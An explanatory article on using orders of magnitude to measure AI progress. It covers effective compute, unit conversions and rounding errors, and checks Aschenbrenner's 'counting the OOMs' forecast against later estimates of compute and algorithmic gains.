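# Orders of magnitude as a unit of AI progress: what a 3x or 10x gain means and where the unit misleads

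## Orders of magnitude, effective compute and the arithmetic of conversion

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a quantity that grows from 1 to 1,000 has grown by three orders of magnitude. Researchers who study the pace of AI use the unit because the quantities behind AI progress have grown by such large factors. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Training compute of frontier AI models* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is roughly 1,700 times as many, or a difference of 3.2 orders of magnitude.

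Forecasters also measure improvements in training methods in orders of magnitude and add them to the growth in computation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the practice famous in 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* that forecasts AI by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). The sum can be no more accurate than the conversions behind it. Small errors in those conversions are easy to make, and they matter because they multiply.

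### Operations, training compute and effective compute

Computers store most non-whole numbers as floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation in which a fixed-length string of digits is scaled by a power of some base. One calculation on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Some duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a count of these operations, so *Article 3* defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP count measures the amount of calculation, while FLOP per second is the usual measure of a chip's speed. The looser word "compute" can mean the operations, the speed or the chips themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes in a footnote.

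Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Companies seldom publish it, so researchers estimate it. The standard formula, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out, is

C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that training tunes) and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Dividing 3 × 10²³ by six times that number gives about 290 billion tokens.

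Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge and varied body of data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples from a chosen domain or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model must first generate the answers it then trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up the compute for generating the answers, running a reference copy of the model over them, and training on them. If a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step, as researchers usually assume, each generated token takes about 10N operations instead of 6N.

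Total training compute is the sum of the compute used in each stage. Suppose pre-training takes 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 10²³, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁴. If the developer then uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 2 × 10²⁴, which is 1.8 times the old one. An increase of one order of magnitude (OOM) in reinforcement learning compute therefore raises total training compute by 0.26 OOM.

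A better method can have the same effect as a larger computer. If a new method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the operations, each operation does the work of three old ones. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates gives the usual definition of effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as an older baseline therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against that baseline. The old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, though the actual run performs only 10²⁵.

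Engineers call the efficiency gain a compute multiplier, or a compute-equivalent gain. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* compares a 20% gain to having 20% more chips. The gain is worth slightly more than that, since a cluster with 20% more chips may run only 18% faster because the chips have to wait for one another. The post reserves the term for discoveries that help at every model size. Many discoveries do not, and for those, multiplying the efficiency gain by training compute gives a figure that needs a good deal of qualification. Software progress is the fall over time in the compute that a given capability requires, whether through better algorithms or better data.

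### Why logarithms

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10³ = 1,000. The logarithm of 3 is about 0.48, because 10 to the power 0.48 is about 3. A gain of factor f is log₁₀(f) orders of magnitude, so a 3x gain is about 0.48 of an order.

Logarithms are useful here because they turn multiplication into addition: log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better pre-training algorithms had improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, over a period in which physical compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. In orders of magnitude, this is 4.34 + 6.00 = 10.34. The sum shows that algorithms supplied a bit over four of the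 roughly ten orders of magnitude, a split that the 22-billion figure alone doesn't show.

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are a convenient unit for anything that grows by ratios. If training compute grows fivefold every year, the yearly increase in FLOP keeps getting larger, while the yearly increase in OOMs stays at about 0.7. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which forecasters can easily extend.

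Counting this way also has an empirical basis in scaling laws, which are observed regularities that tie equal ratios of compute to regular changes in performance. In the form that Ho and colleagues start from, a model's prediction error consists of a fixed floor plus terms that shrink as powers of model size and of data. A tenfold increase therefore cuts the reducible part of the error by the same proportion, set by the exponents, whether the starting model is small or huge. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP should then count for as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the later step takes ten times as much compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It could still break at scales nobody has tried, and it concerns technical measures of error. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about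 as much as the scaling laws predicted.

### Converting between units

The table gives the common factors. Its last column counts doublings, which are the link to doubling times.

| Factor | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3x | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| 3.16x | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 2.32 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| 30x | 1.48 | 4.91 |
| 100x | 2.00 | 6.64 |

A 5% improvement is only 0.02 OOM, and it takes about 47 of them to make a factor of ten. Savings stated as percentages need more care, because going from 90% to 99% of compute saved raises the gain from 10x to 100x, a whole order of magnitude. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates cites DistilBERT, a compressed language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its compute, a saving of 33x, or 1.5 OOM.

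Sources state growth rates as a factor per year, as OOMs per year, or as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) per year, and its doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by its OOMs per year. The doubling time of efficiency is the halving time of the compute requirement.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Factor over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
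| 4 months | 8x | 0.90 | 4,096x |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 256x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 0.52 | 116x |
| 8 months | 2.83x | 0.45 | 64x |
| 12 months | 2x | 0.30 | 16x |
| 24 months | 1.41x | 0.15 | 4x |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lets the reader switch between annual multiples, doubling times and orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOM a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year (doubling every 9 months, or 0.40 OOM a year), and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year (doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 OOM a year).

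Doubling and halving times make rates look closer together than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast algorithms for language models improve: a halving of the required compute every 8 months (Epoch AI), 4x a year (a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and around 3x a year (from price data). The corresponding halving times are similar, at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but over four years the gains compound to 64x, 256x and about 81x.

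Growth rates in OOMs per year can be added, provided the underlying factors can be multiplied, but doubling times cannot. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, the total is 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 OOMs a year, or about 14x, and the combined doubling time is a little over 3 months. To calculate this directly from the two doubling times, one adds their reciprocals and inverts the result, as Ho and colleagues do when they combine gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

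Conversion distorts error bars most of all. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ho and colleagues put a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months around the 8-month halving time. That interval converts to gains of anywhere from 64x down to 1.46x a year, or from a factor of 18 million billion down to 30 over nine years. They say they distrust the fast end of the interval.

### Rounding

Aschenbrenner counts 3x as 0.5 OOM and 30x as 1.5. Both are about 0.02 too high, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.16. The error is negligible for a single gain, but when gains are combined, the errors in OOMs add, so the errors in the factor multiply. Ten successive gains of 3x make 3¹⁰, or about 59,000x. Counted as 0.5 OOM each, they make five orders of magnitude, or 100,000x, about 1.7 times the correct figure.

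Rounding the rate of growth causes a larger error because it compounds. *Situational Awareness* uses "~0.5 OOMs/year" as the long-run trend in training compute. Epoch AI, using data up to May 2024, recommends a figure of 4x to 5x a year, which is 0.60 to 0.70 OOM. Over four years, half an OOM a year gives 100x, while 4x a year gives 256x and 5x gives 625x. Dropping 0.1 to 0.2 OOM a year therefore understates four years of growth by a factor of about 2.6 to 6.

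Starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, Epoch AI calculated what each growth rate would have predicted for the largest model when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5x gives about 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. Half an OOM a year would have given 7.5 × 10²⁴, too low by a factor of 2.7 after less than three years.

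For algorithms, the same round number of 0.5 OOM a year is too high rather than too low. An 8-month halving time is 0.45 OOM a year, which gives 64x over four years instead of 100x. The two errors partly cancel when a forecaster adds compute to algorithms, but this is a coincidence that would not hold if either estimate changed. Carrying two decimals and rounding only at the end avoids both errors.

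### Checking a published pair of numbers

Papers often report the same growth twice, as a total and as a yearly rate. A reader can check whether the two agree by dividing the base-10 logarithm of the total growth factor by the number of years and raising ten to the result, which gives the yearly factor.

Epoch AI's dashboard gives a rate of 5x a year and a total of about 10,000x since 2020. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate 10,000x, or four orders of magnitude, takes 5.7 years.

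The 22,000x gain from algorithms is more troublesome because it doesn't match the halving time that Ho and colleagues report. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 22,000x as the gain between 2012 and 2023. That is 4.34 OOMs over eleven years, or 0.39 OOMs (2.5x) a year. Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months implies 2.83x a year, which would have produced about 93,000x over the same period, about four times the cited gain.

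The explanation is that the 22,000x covers only 2014 to 2023, while the dataset of Ho and colleagues and the period in their abstract both run from 2012 to 2023. According to a footnote, the figure starts in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model in the dataset whose training compute is known. Over nine years, 22,000x is 3.04x a year, or a halving time of 7.5 months. The conference version reports the same halving time as the median across all the statistical models tested, and nine years at that pace give 21,600x.

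The companion figure, a million-fold growth in physical compute, is based on a doubling every six months. At that rate, compute grows only 262,000x in nine years and takes ten to grow a million-fold. Counting from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023 does give ten years, and 22,000x over that period means 2.72x a year, with a halving time of 8.3 months. The check therefore firmly rules out eleven years but doesn't quite decide between nine and ten, though the paper gives the period as nine.

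The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly rate and a multi-year total that are inconsistent. Its central estimate for algorithmic efficiency is a gain of 3x a year, with a plausible range of 2x to 6x, and it states that at the upper bound models could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a gain of 6x a year compounds to 216x in three years and about 1,300x in four. A total of 10x to 100x over four years corresponds to yearly factors between 1.8 and 3.2, which is roughly the lower half of the Report's range. A regulator who used the printed total to plan for the worst case would be planning for something close to the central estimate.

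### Shares of a total

When several causes of progress are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), the natural way to calculate each one's share is to divide its OOMs by the total OOMs. Dividing the factors instead gives a different number, and people confuse the two.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the gains from training data and model design in small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data increased compute efficiency 12.0x and better models increased it 3.7x. The analysis describes this as 3.24x more gains from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. In orders of magnitude, the gains are 1.08 and 0.57, so data contributed 1.9 times as much as models, or about 66% of the total.

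The figure of 3.24 correctly measures how many times more compute a developer would need with only the new models than with only the new data. It is less suitable as a measure of relative importance because it grows as the period gets longer. If both trends continued at the same pace for another six years, the gains would be 144x and 13.7x, and their ratio would rise to 10.5 even though the balance between data and models had not changed. The ratio of the OOMs would still be 1.9.

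Shares of a logarithm can also mislead by making a large factor look small. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total algorithmic gain of 3,360x. They attribute 352x to replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and another 3.7x to a better balance between model size and data. Together these make 1,300x, or 3.11 of the 3.53 OOMs, which is the 88% the paper reports. The remaining 12% is a factor of 2.6, which is worth a great deal of money to a company with a billion-dollar training bill.

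A share of algorithmic gains can also be expressed as time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed a factor of about 7 to a total algorithmic gain of 20,000, or 20% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain took nine years, so the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

All of these are shares of effective compute, which is an input, and shares of the resulting improvement can differ. In the estimate by Ho and colleagues, physical compute supplied 6.00 of the 10.34 OOMs, or 58%. They also divided up the fall in prediction error, averaging each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By that measure, the growth of models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

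## How compute, algorithms and post-training were added into one total

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner divides the progress of language models into three parts: raw training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling". Algorithmic efficiency covers methods that produce a better base model, the model as it stands after pre-training. "Unhobbling" is his word for gains that release abilities a model already has, for instance by letting it reason step by step or use tools. He estimates each part for the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then projects it to the end of 2027.

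| Line | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Sum of the two | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot, no figure | From chatbot to agent, no figure |

### The evidence for each line

The compute estimate has the firmest support. Aschenbrenner takes Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and describes the growth as 3,000x to 10,000x. The low end of these figures is actually 2,000x, which would lower the bottom of the total from 4.5 to 4.3 OOMs. Most of this growth came from spending. Moore's law, the trend toward denser chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best. His projection is therefore largely a forecast of investment.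 He thinks two more OOMs, which would require a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, are very likely by the end of 2027, and that three, which would require one costing over $100 billion, are plausible.

For algorithms he starts from image recognition, where researchers published their methods for a decade. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Ho and colleagues found a similar rate for language models. Four years at that rate give 2 OOMs, his upper figure. His lower figure allows for the possibility that only two years of progress separate GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2 and OpenAI says it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022.

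Leading companies no longer publish their efficiency gains, so Aschenbrenner relies here on the prices they charge for running models. He says the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly 1,000x in under two years. According to his footnote, the cost fell about 20x from Google's Minerva, which made 64 attempts at each problem, to GPT-4, and about another 30x from GPT-4 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Together these make 600x, or 2.8 OOMs, which is less than 1,000x, but he meant both factors to be conservative.

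Aschenbrenner also notes that GPT-4 cost about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 had. By the usual rule for balancing model size against data, the number of parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute, and the cost of running a model roughly follows its parameters. A flat price therefore suggests that algorithms supplied half the growth. He rightly calls this calculation "very naive". Prices also reflect profit margins, newer chips and engineering that makes a model faster to run but no easier to train. A developer can even cut running costs by training a small model for longer than is efficient, which lowers the price but makes training less efficient. Aschenbrenner concedes in his footnotes that efficiency in training and efficiency in running a model can differ. His estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs rests on the yearly trend, with prices as supporting evidence, so this weakness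 affects it less.

The evidence on unhobbling comes in three different measures: a compute ratio, a ratio of model sizes and a success rate. Getting a model to write out its reasoning was worth more than a 10x increase in compute on mathematics problems. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as an untuned one over 100 times larger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that GPT-4's success rate on a set of practical tasks rose from 5% for the base model to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and supporting software.

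Aschenbrenner leaves post-training gains out of both sums, writing that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale". But he judges them to be at least roughly similar in size to the gains from compute and algorithms. Taken literally, this would add between 1 and 4 OOMs to the total for GPT-2 to GPT-4, depending on which of the two they are compared with.

### From the total to AI researchers by 2027

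The best guess of about 5 OOMs is a little higher than the parts suggest. Two OOMs of algorithms and the two of compute that he calls very likely make four. The total reaches five with the $100 billion cluster. Applying his trend of 1 OOM a year to the whole period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027 also gives about five, because that period is 4.8 years rather than four.

Aschenbrenner calculates that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train an equivalent model in one minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this is the 5-OOM case. At 3 OOMs the same job would take about two hours, and at 6 OOMs about eight seconds.

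Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of capability on a comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. If about five OOMs produced the jump from preschooler to high-schooler, he reasons, another five should produce an equal jump, from high-schooler to somebody with a PhD. Unhobbling would also turn the chatbot into an agent that can work alone for weeks. He concludes that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

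Adding the gains together is arithmetic, but the argument also extrapolates the trends in compute and algorithms, which anyone can check year by year. It further assumes that models improve predictably with effective compute, an empirical claim with decent support. Besides the scaling laws for prediction error, Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems followed a smooth trend over 6 OOMs of compute.

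The school ladder is an analogy. Nobody has measured the step from preschooler to high-schooler in the same unit as the step from high-schooler to researcher, so equal numbers of OOMs need not produce equal steps. The only past jump to go by is GPT-2 to GPT-4, and effective compute didn't produce it alone, since GPT-4 had post-training and the original GPT-2 did not. The low end of the forecast, three OOMs, wouldn't repeat that jump anyway, because Aschenbrenner's figures imply about three OOMs for GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is one rung of the ladder.

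A deeper problem with the analogy is that it compares what a child and a model can do on a given day and ignores what they can learn. A preschooler can learn to become a researcher, but GPT-2 could not plan its own learning, and the count gives no basis for predicting at which OOM that ability should appear. The idea of hobbling also makes the comparison hard to refute. When GPT-4 fails at something teenagers find easy, a defender can always blame hobbling rather than a lack of intelligence.

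### What the OOMs are OOMs of

Critics have complained that the unit changes meaning within the essay, and the text supports them. Aschenbrenner first promises to trace all three lines in units of effective compute, but his main chart covers only base models, without unhobbling. He measures the fall in the price of MATH answers in OOMs of running cost. Later he counts OOMs of "test-time compute", the computation a model uses to answer. A model that could use millions of tokens on a problem instead of hundreds would gain four OOMs.

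He suggests that those four might be worth three OOMs of pre-training, using a conversion rate from experiments with the board game Hex. He doesn't add these three OOMs to his forecast. Doing so would raise it from 5 OOMs to 8, a thousandfold difference. But a reader who sees "OOMs" in every paragraph could easily add them, or could conclude from the OOMs of input that intelligence itself is growing tenfold a year.

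The best defence of the total is that Aschenbrenner presents it as rough. FLOP can be measured, effective compute has a definition, and he identifies unhobbling as the component that is hard to measure. He calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and writes that "the error bars are large". He also says the forecast could fail if developers run out of text. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while one deduplicated copy of Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, held about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes.

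This defence works well for the sum, since a range from 1,000x to 1,000,000x is hardly false precision. It works less well for the essay's conclusion, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", which doesn't reflect that thousandfold range.

Aschenbrenner uses the unit more carefully in an addendum, where he argues that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over OOMs of effective compute instead of over years. If nobody knows how many OOMs AGI requires, it is most likely to arrive when effective compute is growing fastest. He expects effective compute to grow by over 10 OOMs this decade, then slowly after the early 2030s, because nobody can repeat the move from million-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar training runs or the switch from general-purpose to specialised chips. He adds that if the scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI may be a long way off.

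### Later totals

Other forecasters kept the method and changed the rates. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord combines two of Epoch AI's estimates, a 4x yearly growth in compute and a 3x yearly fall in the compute that a given result requires. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, arrived at a higher total in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). He rounded it to 15x a month later, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

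| Source | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Combined | OOMs per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (June 2024) | 3.2x | 3.2x | 10x | 1.00 | 10,000x |
| Forethought (January 2025) | 4x | 3x | 12x | 1.08 | 21,000x |
| Redwood Research (May 2025) | 3.5x | 4.5x | 16x | 1.20 | 62,000x |

The totals measure different things, even though they look close. Ord's 3x comes from work on pre-training. Greenblatt chose 4.5x because prediction error misses much of how reinforcement learning and better data improve performance on real tasks. His algorithm factor therefore includes some of what Aschenbrenner counted as unhobbling. He calls the number a best guess from eyeballing recent gains and says he would be sympathetic to a much higher one.

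Greenblatt's compute factor is lower than Ord's because it leaves out the growth that came from longer training runs. Spending on training grew about 2.6x a year and computation per dollar about 1.35x, which multiply to 3.5x. Longer runs account for the rest of Epoch AI's faster trend. Greenblatt doubts that runs will keep getting longer, because a company that commits to a long run can't use what its researchers discover in the meantime.

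Ord draws a less optimistic conclusion from his 12x figure. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each such step, but they don't change how steeply that requirement rises from one step to the next.

### The record to late 2026

The next table projects Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 forward at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year and compares the result with estimates for later models. The last row comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), which infers training compute from the number of chips companies had available. The comparison in that row assumes a mid-year date.

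| Model | Date | Estimated FLOP | Aschenbrenner's trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.3x |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.4x |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.6x |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.6x |
| Largest models of 2026 | Mid-2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x |

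So the largest runs have stayed somewhat above the line, while OpenAI, whose models supplied the original trend, fell below it. Growth has also slowed. Measured from GPT-4, it averages about 5x a year up to Grok 3, 3.9x up to Grok 4 and 3.5x up to Nesov's figure for 2026. Epoch AI's trend of 5x a year (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x) is steeper because it starts in 2020 and includes the fast growth before GPT-4. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate.

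These estimates are uncertain. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nesov assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak speed, and guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is in the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP class. He estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ten times Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI was well ahead of Aschenbrenner's trend in early 2025 if Nesov is right, but well behind it if Epoch AI is.

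GPT-5 broke with the pattern more clearly. Each GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so GPT-5 should have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, but it took less than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments. Reasoning training, a form of post-training, offered comparable gains with far less compute.

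Counting only final training runs misses part of this spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected budget for research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The hardware for Aschenbrenner's two further OOMs now exists. Transformer cites an estimate of 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4, each about a third as good as the newer H100. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in September 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. This is 84 times the power of GPT-4's cluster, or 1.9 OOMs more, and the $35 billion cost is in the range Aschenbrenner gave. Companies plan to go further. According to Transformer, OpenAI has made deals for computing power that could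 bring its spending to more than $1 trillion. Three OOMs over GPT-4 would take a cluster about twelve times the size of New Carlisle, or a much longer training run.

His estimate of half an OOM a year for algorithms has held up or proved too low, depending on what one counts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares two families of open models and estimates about 3.5x a year, or 0.54 OOM. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes post-training, so it covers more than his algorithm estimate did.

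If algorithms improve at the slower rate of 3x a year, they gain 2.3 OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. Nesov's guess of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2027 model would add 2.5 OOMs of compute. The total would be 4.8 OOMs, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's best guess.

Aschenbrenner put no number on unhobbling, but the specific changes he predicted have largely happened. He complained in 2024 that models didn't think before they spoke and couldn't use a computer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September and an agent that operates a web browser the following January. Greenblatt judged in May 2025 that algorithms, in his broad sense of the word, had driven most of the progress of the previous two years, and that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than the best then available. If Greenblatt is right, the total came out about as forecast, but much of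 the improvement came from unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner had not counted.

The forecast of AI researchers has a year left to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR's measurements are easier to relate to a job because they give the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* lists these lengths at 80% reliability: 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and 186 minutes for Claude Mythos.

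Projections of that series to the end of 2027 differ widely depending on which model comes last in it. From o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, task length grew 3.7x a year, which would lead to tasks of about 17 hours, or two working days. Including Claude Mythos, dated to about a year after o3, raises the growth rate to 6x a year and the projected length to about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

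## How the size of an algorithmic gain is measured

Researchers can roughly count the operations in a training run, but they can't measure the gain from a better algorithm that way. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how the old method would perform at a larger scale, and usually nobody has done that training run.

### Reading a gain off a graph

To measure an algorithmic gain, a researcher plots capability against the logarithm of training compute for several models trained with the old method and draws a line through them. The researcher then trains a model with the new method and plots it on the same graph. If the new method is better, its point lies above the line. The horizontal distance from the point to the line is the gain in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

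Suppose models trained with the old method score 40 points at 10²³ FLOP, 50 at 10²⁴ and 60 at 10²⁵. A model trained with the new method at 10²⁴ FLOP scores 55. By interpolation, the old method would reach 55 at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, halfway between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. The gain is therefore 3.2x, or 0.5 orders of magnitude.

Dividing the improvement in score by the slope of the old line gives the same answer. Here, 5 points divided by 10 points per OOM is 0.5 OOM, or about 3x. If the old method had gained only 5 points per OOM, the same improvement would count as 10x, and at 2 points per OOM it would count as 316x. A technique can therefore have an enormous compute-equivalent gain on a test simply because extra compute barely raises scores on that test.

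The name comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which adds the condition that both models must make the best use of their compute. The paper's own estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, does not meet this condition, because the largest model in the comparison, Google's PaLM 540B, was trained on too little data for its size. This made scaling up look less useful than it was, so the estimate overstates the gain from prompting.

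One could also define the gain the other way round, as the compute that the new method saves in reaching the old method's score. The two definitions agree if the old and new lines are parallel. Otherwise, the gain depends on scale.

Often there are too few models to draw a line, so Davidson and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20x.

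Their estimates are less reliable when they extrapolate. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the compute, and a new AI agent design scored 39 points more than an older one. Assuming that every 15 points takes another tenfold increase in compute, they calculate a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400x, which they call very uncertain. Two models are too few to test that assumption, because a straight line fits any two points.

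### The least compute that reaches a given score

One can get a yearly rate by fixing a score and tracking the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope was 1.21 OOMs a year, or 16x. A weighted mean, with weights he chose himself, was 1.76 OOMs, or nearly 60x.

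The estimated rate varied enormously between individual thresholds. At 45 points it was almost 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months. At 50 points it was 2.1x a year, based on two models released five weeks apart. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, including xAI's Grok 4, the rate at 50 points rose to a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year.

Epoch AI's Gradient Updates explains how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. But the month between the releases reflects the companies' schedules. They had been using different methods all along, and OpenAI did not discover a fivefold improvement in that month.

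Errors in the data tend to push the rate up as well. The method keeps only the model that used the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated will set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200x a year until he corrected the database's figures for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments that the spread of results showed the method to be unreliable. He also thought that two models trained with very large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the headline figure. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so Shah withdrew the second claim. He still objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that they can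 make up for less training compute by thinking longer when they answer. Even so, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were similar. Scher predicted a 20x fall in the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models on the index, and Shah predicted a fall of about 13x.

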